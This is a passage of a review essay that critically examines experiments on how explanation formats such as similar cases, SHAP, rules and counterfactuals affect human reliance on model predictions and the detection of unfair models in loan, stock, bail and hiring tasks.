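- Inductive reasoning goes from particular cases to a general conclusion. Participants saw the three most similar days in the training data, with the date, price, indicators and model's prediction for each.
- Abductive reasoning looks for the likeliest cause of something observed. Participants saw the indicators in a table whose cells were coloured by SHAP value, red for a rise and blue for a fall.
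- Deductive reasoning applies a general rule to a case. Participants saw a rule with a threshold for each indicator, and how much precision it would lose without each condition.

The inductive table showed the model's prediction for each similar day, but not whether the price actually rose afterwards. A determined participant might have worked that out by finding the date on the price chart.

The researchers counted confidence of 75 to 90 per cent as high and 12 to 55 per cent as low. At each level, they selected equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions. A prediction shown with 85 per cent confidence was therefore no more likely to be correct than one shown with 30 per cent, so trusting the higher figure, though sensible, did not help people identify correct predictions.

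When the model's confidence was high, people made the right decision 43.0 per cent of the time with similar days, 52.5 per cent with SHAP and 50.5 per cent with rules. When its confidence was low, they did best with no explanation, at 52.4 per cent. Cau and colleagues conclude that designers should explain confident predictions with feature attributions or rules, and leave out explanations when the model is unsure. They suggest that similar days did badly because each one added a row of indicators that took as much work to interpret as the original problem.

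The evidence for ranking the formats is weaker than this advice implies. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so even the best format barely helped. The significant results compare each format's change in accuracy between low and high confidence with the change when there was no explanation. They don't directly compare SHAP or rules with similar days. With about 92 decisions per format at high confidence, a simple test of the difference between 52.5 and 43.0 per cent gives a p-value of about .2.

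### Did similar days increase overreliance?

The table lists how often people followed the model, because their accuracy doesn't show how often they followed wrong predictions. Cau and colleagues report some of these rates, and the rest are approximations from their regression coefficients.

| Explanation | High confidence, wrong | High confidence, right | Low confidence, wrong | Low confidence, right |
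|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar days | 53% | 39% | 48% | 46% |
| SHAP | 41% | 46% | 52% | 33% |
| Rules | 54% | 55% | 55% | 39% |
| None | 63% | 39% | 37% | 46% |

For high-confidence predictions, showing similar days led to more overreliance than SHAP, about as much as rules, and less than giving no explanation. Each figure comes from about 46 decisions, so a gap of 12 points could easily be chance. The experiment gives some reason to prefer SHAP to similar days for these predictions, but it doesn't show that similar days increase overreliance compared with no explanation.

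Both people who saw no explanation and people who saw similar days followed confident predictions more often when the predictions were wrong than when they were right. This may be due to how the cases were selected. When a model is confident and wrong, the indicators have probably pointed clearly in the wrong direction, which would also mislead a novice reading them.

Two experiments outside tabular data give stronger evidence that examples can mislead. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 659 people to identify a handwritten digit and 665 others to judge whether a review was good, average or bad. When the network was certain about a digit, people who saw three similar digits made more mistakes than people who saw no explanation (p = .002) or a heat map of the important pixels (p = .008). The harm was clearest when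 the network was wrong. Examples did not significantly change accuracy on reviews. When the network was certain about a review, people followed it more with examples than with highlighted words (p = .036), but not significantly more than with no explanation.

### True outcomes or the model's predictions?

The most obvious difference between the income and stock-market experiments is what people learned about the similar cases. In the income task, they could see that the model had been wrong about similar people, whereas in the stock-market task they saw only its predictions. The digit experiment also gave people no sign of errors, because the similar digits all belonged to the class the network had predicted. If the network mistook a 1 for a 7, people would see three 7s. Cau and colleagues say this selection is why examples persuaded people even when the network was wrong.

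Two earlier results fit this explanation. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin showed only neighbours that their model had predicted correctly, one from each class, so people could not learn about the model's errors from them. Van der Waa and colleagues also used past situations in which the insulin advice had been correct, and people followed the advice more often. The best evidence comes from the income experiment, where seeing similar people did little to protect participants against the model's errors unless the model had been wrong about both of those people.

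Still, adding true outcomes to the stock-market table might have changed very little. The neighbours came from the model's training data, and a forest with 300 deep trees usually reproduces most of the outcomes it was trained on, so the predictions for the similar days were probably close to what had happened. The income model must have fitted its training data more loosely, because about a quarter of the neighbours that people saw had a wrong prediction. Neighbours from data the model was not trained on would give a fair picture of its mistakes.

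True outcomes also help only if the model's errors cluster among similar cases, as they did in the income experiment. There, the model was wrong about both neighbours for a third of its wrong predictions and none of its correct ones. If its errors had been scattered at random, the figure would have been roughly 6 per cent for both groups. Share prices over a single week depend heavily on chance, so a model's mistakes about similar days may be much less useful for judging today's prediction.

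### Displayed confidence and difficulty

The displayed confidence may not explain why similar days failed, although a misleading figure can cause overreliance by itself. Without an explanation, people followed 37 per cent of wrong predictions at low confidence and 63 per cent at high confidence (p = .024), a strong effect. With similar days, the share rose only from 48 to 53 per cent, so there is no sign that the examples made a high figure more persuasive. Examples also misled people in the digit experiment, which did not display the network's confidence, so they can cause overreliance without a confidence figure.

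Task difficulty explains another part of the conflict. Most people have some idea of which jobs pay well, and participants judged 61 per cent of incomes correctly on their own. Novice traders had little basis for a strong view of the outcome or for deciding which indicators made two days alike, so they would have struggled to use similar days however the table was designed. But difficulty can't explain the whole conflict, because examples also caused errors with handwritten digits, which most people can read without help.

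Chen and colleagues expect similar cases with true outcomes to be especially useful to people who know little about a subject, because recognising a visible mistake by the model takes no expertise. They point to the five participants across both tasks who did worst alone, whose accuracy rose from 43.8 per cent to 52.5 per cent with similar cases. But people chosen for their low scores tend to improve on a second test anyway, and these five would have reached 62.5 per cent by always following the model.

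The participants' backgrounds may also matter. Most participants in the income and biography experiment had worked with machine learning and knew that a model can fail on a whole group of similar cases. The traders were ordinary online participants and might not have drawn the same conclusion from two wrong predictions. Two of the stock-market researchers have since compared explanation formats on loan applications, but none of the experiments described here showed people the same neighbours with different labels. Such a test would need three groups, shown the model's predictions, the true outcomes or both, with neighbours from outside the training data. It would be easy to run with incomes but harder with real loans, because neighbours who were refused a loan have no repayment record and could be shown only with the model's prediction.

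## Four formats on the same loan applications

Hase and Bansal's income experiment included attributions, rules, counterfactuals and prototypes, but its participants only had to predict the model's output. Federico Maria Cau and Lucio Davide Spano, who also worked on the stock-market experiment, compared how all four formats help people make decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people recruited online, split into six groups of about 48, approved or refused loan applications.

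| Group | Help shown with the application |
|---|---|
| No AI | None |
| AI alone | The model's prediction, its confidence, and its accuracy on test data (83%) |
| Similar cases | The same, plus the three nearest past applications and the model's prediction for each |
| SHAP | The same, plus a bar chart of every feature's signed contribution |
| Rules | The same, plus an Anchors rule with its precision and coverage |
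| Counterfactuals | The same, plus three altered applications from DiCE |

The model was a random forest trained on a public dataset of 614 loan requests. It used eleven features, such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants had little experience of approving loans, rating it 1.8 out of 5 on average. They decided on eight practice applications, learning the right answer after each, and then on eight more without feedback. They earned 12 pence for each correct decision. They saw the model's prediction before giving any answer of their own.

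### Five right predictions out of eight

Cau and Spano chose eight applications to balance whether the model was right, whether it was confident, what it predicted, and what the true answer was. With one application for every combination, the model would have been right half the time. Their set instead had a second low-confidence, correct approval in place of a low-confidence, wrong refusal, so the model was right on five of the eight, or 62.5 per cent. They deliberately included this many errors to see how far people would over-rely on the model.

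The screen showed the model's accuracy as 83 per cent throughout. Participants could have learned during practice that this figure was too high for the cases they were seeing, because three of the eight practice predictions were also wrong.

The next table lists the eight scored applications. The percentages appear to cover the 240 people who saw a prediction.

| Model's prediction | Confidence | Right or wrong | People who followed it |
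|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | High | Right | 90% |
| Refuse | High | Right | 85% |
| Approve | Low | Right | 71% |
| Approve | Low | Right | 56% |
| Refuse | Low | Right | 44% |
| Approve | High | Wrong | 85% |
| Refuse | High | Wrong | 73% |
| Approve | Low | Wrong | 72% |

The displayed confidence was misleading, since the model was right on two of its four confident predictions and three of its four unsure ones. People followed 84 per cent of the confident predictions and 61 per cent of the unsure ones. They followed 77 per cent of wrong predictions and 70 per cent of right ones. Overall, they made the right decision 52 per cent of the time, about 10 percentage points less often than if they had always followed the model.

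Cau and Spano conclude that people rely more on a model when its confidence is high (p < .01). The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because each application always appeared with the same confidence. A forest's confidence tends to be higher for clear-cut applications, and people may have agreed with it on those without looking at the confidence figure. The group without AI decided on the same eight applications, so its answers would show how often people agree with the model without seeing its predictions.

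### The planned test

Cau and Spano expected people shown SHAP to make more correct decisions than any other group. They tested five hypotheses with models of this kind, so they divided the usual threshold of .05 by five and required a p-value below .01.

| Format | Effect on the log-odds of a correct decision | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | +0.34 | 0.16 | .035 |
| Counterfactuals | +0.39 | 0.16 | .015 |

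The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Someone who would otherwise be right 50 per cent of the time would be right 58 per cent with SHAP and 60 per cent with counterfactuals. Neither effect met the threshold, and no two groups differed significantly.

In the abstract, however, Cau and Spano write that feature-based explanations did not enhance accuracy and that counterfactuals did. The planned test does not support this distinction, because both formats missed the threshold and their estimates differ by less than a third of either standard error. In the discussion, Cau and Spano claim only that counterfactuals potentially increase accuracy. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a summary from their research group, reports that counterfactuals had effects on reliance and mental effort but not on accuracy.

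Both formats' effects would have been significant at a threshold of .05, but they are differences from a reference group, apparently the people who had no AI. Anyone who did better than that group may have benefited from the prediction rather than the explanation. To isolate the explanation's effect, an experimenter has to compare people who saw it with people who saw the prediction alone, and that comparison was not significant for any format.

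The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. With a standard error of 0.16 and a significance threshold of .01, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 63 per cent correct, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

### Did counterfactuals help when the model was right or when it was wrong?

Cau and Spano also explored whether the effect of each format depended on the model being right. The part of their analysis that concerns counterfactuals can be written as

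change in log-odds of a correct decision = 0.87 × C − 0.84 × C × R

C is 1 for people who saw counterfactuals, and R marks whether the prediction was right. The effect of C is 0.87 (p = .0015), and its interaction with R is −0.84 (p = .013). If R is 1 for right predictions, counterfactuals raised the log-odds by 0.87 when the model was wrong and by 0.03 when it was right. If R is 1 for wrong predictions, the two figures swap. The paper doesn't state the coding, but it can be worked out from the results for reliance.

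Let w be the effect of counterfactuals on the log-odds of a correct decision when the model was wrong, and r the effect when it was right. Cau and Spano describe the interaction as one with correct predictions, so

r − w = −0.84

A loan decision has only two possible answers. Following a right prediction is therefore always correct, and following a wrong one is always a mistake. If counterfactuals changed the log-odds of a correct decision by r and w, they changed the log-odds of following the model by r and −w. The interaction for reliance, which the paper gives as +0.98 (p = .005), is then

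r − (−w) = r + w = 0.98

Solving the two equations gives w = 0.91 and r = 0.07. Because w is close to the separately reported 0.87, that figure must be the effect for wrong predictions. The small mismatch is unsurprising, because the two interactions come from separately fitted models. The calculation assumes that both models used the same reference group.

The standard errors support the same reading. With 48 people per group each judging three wrong predictions, there are 144 decisions per group, which would give a standard error of roughly 0.27 for the difference between two groups, the same figure as in the paper. Five right predictions per person would give about 0.2.

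Counterfactuals therefore seem to have helped when the model was wrong but made little difference when it was right. For applications the model got wrong, an effect of 0.87 would raise the share of people judging correctly from, say, 20 per cent in the reference group to 37 per cent. For applications it got right, an effect of 0.03 would raise that share from, say, 70 per cent to 71 per cent.

Cau and Spano interpret the coefficients differently. They write that counterfactuals increased reliance when predictions were correct, but also that counterfactuals may sometimes confuse people when predictions are correct. These claims can't both be true, since people who follow correct predictions more often also make more correct decisions. The interaction of +0.98 means only that counterfactuals' effect on how often people followed the model was higher when it was right than when it was wrong.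 Nearly all of that difference came from people following fewer wrong predictions. Cau and Spano's suggestion that counterfactuals may reduce overreliance fits this result better.

### Better judgement or less trust?

In the pretrial experiment, diverse counterfactuals also improved people's answers when the model was wrong, but this could have happened because people moved away from its score on every case. The loan results are stronger evidence that people became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, because the interaction for reliance was +0.98. It would have been zero if counterfactuals had only made people less willing to follow the model, lowering the log-odds of following right and wrong predictions equally.

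The evidence is still weak. Cau and Spano looked for interactions between four formats and two properties of the predictions (confidence and correctness) on three measures, which makes at least 24 tests. If there were no real effects, 24 independent tests would produce at least one p-value of .005 or lower about 11 per cent of the time. The results for accuracy and reliance also don't confirm each other, because both describe the same decisions.

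A more serious limitation is that everyone saw the same three wrong predictions. A revealing set of counterfactuals for just one of those applications could have produced much of the effect. The analysis allowed for differences between people but not between applications, so we can't tell from its p-values how well the result would hold for other loans.

If the reference group is the group without AI, then people who saw a wrong prediction with counterfactuals judged the application more accurately than people who saw no prediction. That would be surprising, because wrong advice usually pulls people towards the wrong answer. Cau and Spano have made their analysis materials public, and a count of how many wrong predictions each group accepted would make the result much easier to interpret.

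The benefit would also be smaller in ordinary use. A model that is right 83 per cent of the time makes 17 errors in 100 applications. If counterfactuals raised the share of errors that people catch from 20 to 37 per cent, and changed nothing else, people would make about three more correct decisions per 100.

Similar cases had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or effort. They looked almost the same on the screen as counterfactuals, since both formats showed three applications in a table and highlighted the values that differed from the applicant's. If counterfactuals did help, the layout can't have been the reason. A likelier reason is that every counterfactual had the opposite prediction, so the highlighted values showed what would have changed the model's answer. The similar cases might all have had the same prediction as the applicant, and they were shown without their true outcomes,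 as in the stock-market experiment.

### Effort and understanding

After each decision, participants rated its difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). Cau and Spano use this rating as their measure of cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires. Ratings were 0.41 points lower for confident predictions than for unsure ones (p < .01). This result has the same weakness as the reliance result, since applications that the model classifies confidently may also be easier for people.

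For counterfactuals, the interaction between format and right predictions was −0.48 points (p = .0009), the smallest p-value of the three interactions involving counterfactuals. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals reduced effort when the model was right. As with reliance, the interaction alone doesn't show this. It would be about the same if counterfactuals made decisions about wrong predictions half a point harder and left the others unchanged. People would then have worked harder when there was an error to find, which would fit the accuracy results better. Distinguishing these possibilities requires the effect of counterfactuals on difficulty when the model was wrong, which the paper doesn't give.

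A low rating is not always a good sign, either. People may find a decision easy because the explanation made it clear, or because they accepted the prediction without thinking. The rating also measures how hard the task felt to people, which may differ from how much thought they gave it.

At the end, participants rated how easy the explanations were to understand. Counterfactuals scored significantly lower than SHAP (p = .015), but not significantly lower than similar cases or rules. The counterfactual group also found the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy harder to understand than the group that saw no explanations did (p = .039). That information was the same for both groups, so a confusing explanation may have made the rest of the screen seem confusing too.

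People thus found counterfactuals hard to understand, even though counterfactuals had the best results on wrong predictions, and those results are uncertain. The researchers cite an experiment by Chae and colleagues (2025), which similarly found that counterfactuals improved people's performance but lowered their satisfaction. In the drink-driving experiments, by contrast, people preferred counterfactuals to causal sentences. Those counterfactuals changed one feature and were written as a short sentence. DiCE produced three altered applications, and each could differ from the original in several of eleven features, so people may have objected to the amount of detail rather than to counterfactuals themselves.

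Every format attracted both praise and criticism in participants' written comments.

| Format | Favourable comments | Critical comments | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | 11 | 11 | Too little detail to trust fully |
| SHAP | 8 | 10 | No reason given for the weights |
| Rules | 12 | 12 | No reasoning behind the rule |
| Counterfactuals | 6 | 6 | Unclear or hard to trust |

People who saw SHAP or rules wanted to know why the model worked as it did, which no description of its behaviour can explain. One person praised the counterfactuals for showing "which attributes are more important and influential than others", which is the kind of over-reading that Xuan and colleagues measured.

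### Do people who enjoy thinking gain more?

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Explanations take effort to use, so people with more of this trait might benefit more from them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found some support for this in *To Trust or to Think*, which tested three ways of making people think harder about a recommendation before accepting it. These methods reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, and they helped people with a high need for cognition more than people with a low one.

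In the loan experiment, participants rated six statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Cau and Spano split the participants at the median score into a low group of 143 and a high group of 145. They predicted that, among people who saw explanations, the high group would make more correct decisions and find the task easier.

Neither prediction was right. The two groups differed by 0.03 in the log-odds of a correct decision (standard error 0.10, p = .78) and by 0.08 points in rated difficulty (p = .47). Using people's exact scores instead of the two groups did not change these results. The accuracy estimate is fairly precise. Around an accuracy of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 percentage points worse to 6 points better for the high group, so a large average advantage is unlikely. A trait could still matter for one format and not for another without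 producing a difference in the average.

The two groups also gave the same ranking of what had influenced them: the applicant's details first, the explanation second, and the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy third. Cau and Spano had expected the low group to put the explanation last. When the model was confident, however, participants ranked its prediction, confidence and accuracy above the explanation.

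Cau and Spano suggest that the loan task was too complex for even people who enjoy thinking to gain an advantage, or that need for cognition may be a poor predictor of how people use AI. *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025), an earlier experiment on job applications, supports the second suggestion. Participants had to request explanations, which should favour those willing to make an effort. Need for cognition again made no significant difference to accuracy or overreliance, although people with a high need for cognition were more confident in their decisions. Two measures of curiosity also made no significant difference to accuracy or overreliance.

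### SHAP against rules and summaries

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reached a different conclusion about personality after combining the SHAP and rule groups from the loan experiment with two groups from the job experiment. In the job task, people made ten decisions about applicants, each described by ten features such as education and years of programming experience. The model was right on about 78.5 per cent of test cases.

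The combined data cover 242 people. The paper reports 146 in the loan task and 96 in the job task, but these figures are probably swapped, because the loan experiment had only about 96 people in its SHAP and rule groups.

The analysis contrasts "local" explanations of one prediction with "model-centric" explanations of the whole model. This distinction fits the job task, where one group saw feature attributions and the other saw a description of the model's general behaviour. In the loan task, however, the "model-centric" explanations were Anchors rules, which explain one prediction, just as SHAP does. A difference in the combined results could therefore come from either the format (attributions or rules) or the scope (local or global).

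For predictions that were right, feature attributions were associated with more correct decisions (log-odds +0.38, p = .030), and so was high confidence (+1.04, p < .001). The coefficients imply these shares of correct decisions:

| Model's confidence | Rules or summaries | Feature attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

The gain from attributions is about 8 or 9 percentage points, somewhat more than the 6 per cent given in the text. But when the analysis covers only cases where the model was right, making more correct decisions is the same as following the model more often. This table would look the same if attributions had made people follow every prediction more often, right or wrong.

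The researchers analysed only the wrong predictions on which the model was also unsure. To tell whether attributions improved people's judgement, they would also need results for the confident errors. These made up two of the three wrong predictions in the loan experiment, and people followed them even more often than the unsure one.

For the unsure errors, the effect of attributions depended on need for cognition (interaction +1.64, p = .041). The published coefficients, which take the job task as their reference, imply the following overreliance:

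| Need for cognition | Rules or summaries | Feature attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 81% | 62% |
| High | 67% | 80% |

Cau and Spano suggest that attributions give less analytical people something concrete to check, while more analytical people use them to find reasons for the model's answer. They recommend adapting explanations to personality, for instance by withholding attributions from people with a high need for cognition when the model is unsure.

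The evidence is too weak to support that recommendation. The analysis uses 133 decisions, or about 33 for each cell of the table if evenly spread. The reduction among people with a low need for cognition was not significant on its own (p = .10). Although the researchers describe the analysis as confirmatory, they ran it on data from two experiments whose main results they already knew, and neither experiment had found that need for cognition affected accuracy.

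The published figures also conflict. In the text, attributions reduce overreliance from 28 to 11 per cent in the low group and raise it from 17 to 24 per cent in the high group. These rates are far below those implied by the coefficients. They are also hard to reconcile with the loan experiment, where 72 per cent of people followed the only prediction that was both uncertain and wrong.

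## Noticing an unfair model: four explanation styles

Participants in the loan experiment looked for wrong predictions about individual applicants. A model can also treat people worse because of their race or sex, even if most of its predictions are right. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether four styles of explanation help people notice such unfairness in a model that predicts reoffending. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) had compared similar styles for loan, insurance and other decisions.

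| Style | What the reader learns | Closest format |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each input counted for or against the decision | Feature attribution |
| Sensitivity | For each input, the change that would have altered the decision | Counterfactuals that each change one feature |
| Case-based | The most similar case in the training data | Nearest neighbour |
| Demographic | Outcome statistics for people of the same age, gender, occupation and so on | None of the four |

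### How each style could expose a penalty

Suppose the invented lender's model also subtracts 0.3 from the score of everyone in group B, an ethnic group that includes half the applicants. A woman in group B has an income of 50, a debt of 15 and 2 late payments. The model refuses her with a score of −0.2, but it would have approved someone in group A with the same record, with a score of +0.1.

Her input influences are −0.9 for late payments, −0.5 for debt, −0.15 for her group and 0 for income. The group penalty decided her case, but she could easily overlook it because it is the smallest nonzero influence. A sensitivity explanation would show her that she would have got the loan if she had been in group A, which is hard to miss.

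The advantage reverses for a man in group B who earns 40 and is otherwise the same. He scores −0.7, and moving him to group A raises this only to −0.4. The outcome doesn't change, so his sensitivity explanation leaves out the penalty, but his input influences include the −0.15. Attributions can therefore show a small penalty across the whole model, while sensitivity explanations show it only where it changes the outcome.

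The other two styles show the penalty less directly. A similar past case looks unremarkable if the nearest past applicant was also in group B and also failed to get a loan. Demographic statistics would show that the model refuses more people in group B, but not whether the penalty or lower incomes caused the gap.

### Raw and corrected data

Dodge and colleagues trained one model on raw records of US defendants and another on records they had processed to reduce racial bias. About 160 crowdworkers each judged one model with one of the four explanation styles, so each combination had about 20 participants. The researchers chose some predictions that would have flipped if only the defendant's race had changed and some that would not have, and participants rated the fairness of both kinds.

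No explanation style was clearly better than the others at exposing the difference between the two models. In the first analysis, how much correcting the data changed fairness ratings did not depend significantly on the style. It did so only when the researchers added people's views on whether a model should use race at all. That makes sense, because someone who sees nothing wrong with using race has less reason to rate the raw model as unfair. But this result comes from dividing eight small groups further by opinion, so a larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

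The experiment could also have missed a real difference between styles. With 20 people per group, the gap between the models would have to be about 1.25 standard deviations larger for one style than for another to give an 80 per cent chance of detection.

The styles did differ in how well they exposed unequal treatment of individuals. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result as an advantage for local explanations, which include the sensitivity and case-based styles. These helped people see that some cases were less fair than others. Styles that Dodge and colleagues class as global, such as input influence, made people more confident that they understood the model and made the model seem fairer.

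This comparison was easier to get right than the one between models. The same people rated both kinds of defendant, which removes much of the noise from differences between raters. Sensitivity explanations also showed that changing the defendant's race would change the prediction in exactly the cases that the researchers had classed as unfair, so participants only had to react to seeing race mentioned.

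### Lower ratings are not detection

Dodge and colleagues also report that people considered some explanation styles inherently less fair, though the evidence that case-based explanations had this effect was marginal. How fair a style seems is a separate question from whether it helps people detect an unfair model. These invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, illustrate the difference.

| Explanation | Fair model | Unfair model | Average | Gap |
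|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Style X | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Style Y | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

Style X makes any model look worse, while style Y helps people tell the models apart without changing the average rating. An experimenter who tested only the unfair model would see X lower the rating by 1.0 and Y by 0.5, and would wrongly choose X. This difference corresponds to the one between threshold and sensitivity in signal detection theory, and measuring it requires at least two models or cases that differ in fairness.

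Dodge and colleagues' design meets that condition. So does the pretrial experiment, where people who were given complete SHAP lists tended to rate the model as less fair when its racial disparity was larger.

### Four lenders, four explanations

Binns and colleagues invented cases in which a computer had decided against someone, for instance by refusing a loan or promotion, denying the cheapest car insurance or freezing a bank account. People rated on five-point scales whether the process was fair, whether the factors were appropriate and whether the person deserved the outcome. They also rated how well they understood the process.

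In one online study, 325 people in five groups of 65 judged 12 cases each. Four groups each saw one explanation style throughout, and the fifth saw no explanation. Style made little difference to people's judgments, except on the fairness of the process for loans (p = .046) and the appropriateness of the factors (p = .001).

Another 65 people compared all four styles. They read about individuals whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, with each company using a different style of explanation. This time, style affected ratings of the process and of the factors for both loans and insurance (p = .02 or lower for each). For loans, it also affected whether people thought the applicant deserved the refusal (p = .0001).

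Case-based explanations did worst, with people consistently rating them below sensitivity explanations and sometimes below the other styles. Interviews with 19 other people suggest why. One participant objected that an employee might do well even if a similar one had done badly, because other circumstances could have affected the outcome. The same participant liked a sensitivity explanation because the lender had told the applicant what would have led to approval.

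Both reactions are sensible, but they would apply equally to a fair lender. Binns and colleagues did not compare a fair model with an unfair one, and they wrote the explanations themselves instead of computing them from a model. The low ratings for similar cases are therefore evidence about how just a decision feels, not about whether people can detect unfairness. A company that chose sensitivity explanations because of these results might receive fewer complaints without its decisions being any fairer.

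People who felt they understood the process also tended to consider it fair (a correlation of .40). This doesn't show which belief caused the other, but if understanding raises fairness ratings, a clear explanation could lead people to accept an unfair model.

The two studies probably got different results because people in the second could compare styles. Both studies had 65 raters per style, so the difference did not come from having more raters for each one. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and attend to the facts of the case. People who see four explanations side by side are also more likely to look for differences. Someone refused a loan usually has only one lender's explanation to read, so the study in which style hardly mattered is the better guide to that situation.

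### A model that fails Black men

No one seems to have directly replicated either experiment in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test is in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), which uses a model that predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and that everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7 per cent of the time, whereas predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8 per cent of the time.

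Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates. A baseline group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and three similar candidates.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Predictions followed | 82.6% in the third group, 69.5% in the others (p = .0025) |
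| Wrong predictions followed | 89.3% in the third group, 75.3% in the others (p = .008) |
| Fairness across races, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 in the baseline group, 4.8 in each of the others (p = .035) |

In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups with more information.

Correll and colleagues designed the similar candidates to conceal the discrimination, showing whether each one had really passed but not what the model had predicted. Participants might have noticed that the model failed every Black man if they had seen its predictions. In the earlier income experiment, people caught errors when they could see both the predictions and the true outcomes for similar people. Similar cases can leave out information people need to notice unfairness, but the third group also saw the charts, so we can't tell how much the cases contributed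 to the result.

The experiment also had no fair model for comparison, so extra information may have made people less suspicious in general, rather than worse at recognising this particular fault. Only three of the 83 participants gave even a partly correct account of what drove the predictions, so some of the 12 people in the baseline group who doubted the model may have been wary of any such system. Losing that wariness is still harmful when the model is this discriminatory.

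### Gender in view, and gender behind a college

Goyal and colleagues tested signed feature weights on a loan model biased against women. The model predicted on-time repayment for 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women that each participant saw. Profiles stated the applicant's gender in one version and their university instead in the other, with women's colleges as a proxy for gender.

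When gender was in the profile, people shown the weights rated the model as less fair than people shown only its predictions. When the bias worked through the university instead, seeing the weights had no significant effect on the ratings. A small sample is unlikely to be the reason, because the university version had 231 participants and the gender version had 119.

Attributions did not lower ratings in both versions, which suggests that people reacted to what the weights contained. Both models disadvantaged women to the same degree, so people were responding to seeing gender among the weights, not to the size of the disparity. Goyal and colleagues had no fair model, so they could not check whether a harmless weight on gender would have lowered ratings as much.

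Noticing the bias didn't lead people to correct it. In both versions, people who saw the weights accepted fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, which made their decisions less equal. The researchers suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions. In the university version, participants wrote that applicants from women's colleges had not gone to a good college.

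Afterwards, Goyal and colleagues told participants about the model's bias, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. People in the university version, who could still see the weights, then recognised the unfairness more often and made more equal decisions. But their decisions were not significantly more equal than those of people who had been given neither the weights nor this information.

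Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied the same gap between suspecting a model is unfair and correcting its errors, using short biographies instead of tables. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted words relevant to the task. These overrides were no more accurate. Explanations that looked relevant to the task led people to accept errors that fitted gender stereotypes, so people were falsely reassured when an explanation didn't highlight gender.

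### Measuring the bias for people

A designer can also calculate the bias and display it, instead of relying on people to infer it from single cases. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* for a system that suggests job vacancies. Two of their four measures resemble the sensitivity and case-based styles, applied to a whole group. One is the share of people whose suggestion would flip if, for example, their gender changed. The other is the share of each person's nearest neighbours who got the same suggestion.

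Most of the 70 participants, half of them job seekers and half human resources staff, identified the most disadvantaged group, although they did not understand the measures well. The median score on a test of understanding was 39.6 per cent before they used the tool for its main tasks and 43.2 per cent afterwards. The home page already listed the three groups with the highest bias, which must have made the task easier. No comparison group worked from individual explanations.

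Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that a chart of a model's ethnic bias made people's parole decisions fairer. Their 48 participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with simulated AI advice and 32 with both the advice and the chart. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates fell from 27 percentage points alone to 17 with advice and 11 with advice and the chart.

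The number of cases could explain the whole decline. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so chance differences could not cancel out, and these are larger with fewer cases. An unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time, about the average here, would be expected to show a gap of 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect of this kind, but the gaps they observed are no larger than chance alone would produce. Giving people the same number of cases in each condition would remove the problem.

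## How people reason from feature weights and from comparison cases

People may do badly with an explanation because it lacks the information they need or because they don't know how to use the information it contains. Their accuracy doesn't show which. One way to find out is to give the same explanation to a program that is good at finding patterns.

### A program in the participant's place

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained small neural networks to answer the questions that people answer in an experiment. For each question, a network receives what a participant would see, such as a person's record and its LIME weights. It is trained on examples with the right answers, then tested on new ones. The network learns how to use the explanation from these examples, whereas the simulated users in *Anchors* followed instructions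 that the researchers had written. If the network scores higher with the explanation than without it, the explanation contains information that helps answer the question.

The clearest result comes from an invented pricing task. Each item of furniture had a height, a length and a price, and the question was whether the price would rise if the item were longer. Prices closely followed the formula

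price = 30 ± [ (height − h)² − (length − l)² ]

with a new h, l and sign for every item, so memorising one formula was no help.

With the plus sign and l = 12.5, the length term is −1 for items with lengths of both 11.5 and 13.5. The term averages −8.3 over the lengths in that item's data, from 7.5 to 17.5, so SHAP gives length +7.3 in both cases. But making the first item slightly longer raises its price, while making the second longer lowers it. LIME estimates the slope, which is +2 at the first length and −2 at the second. In the invented loan model, LIME and SHAP at least agreed on the sign for late payments, but here only the slope shows whether a slight increase in length would raise or lower the price.

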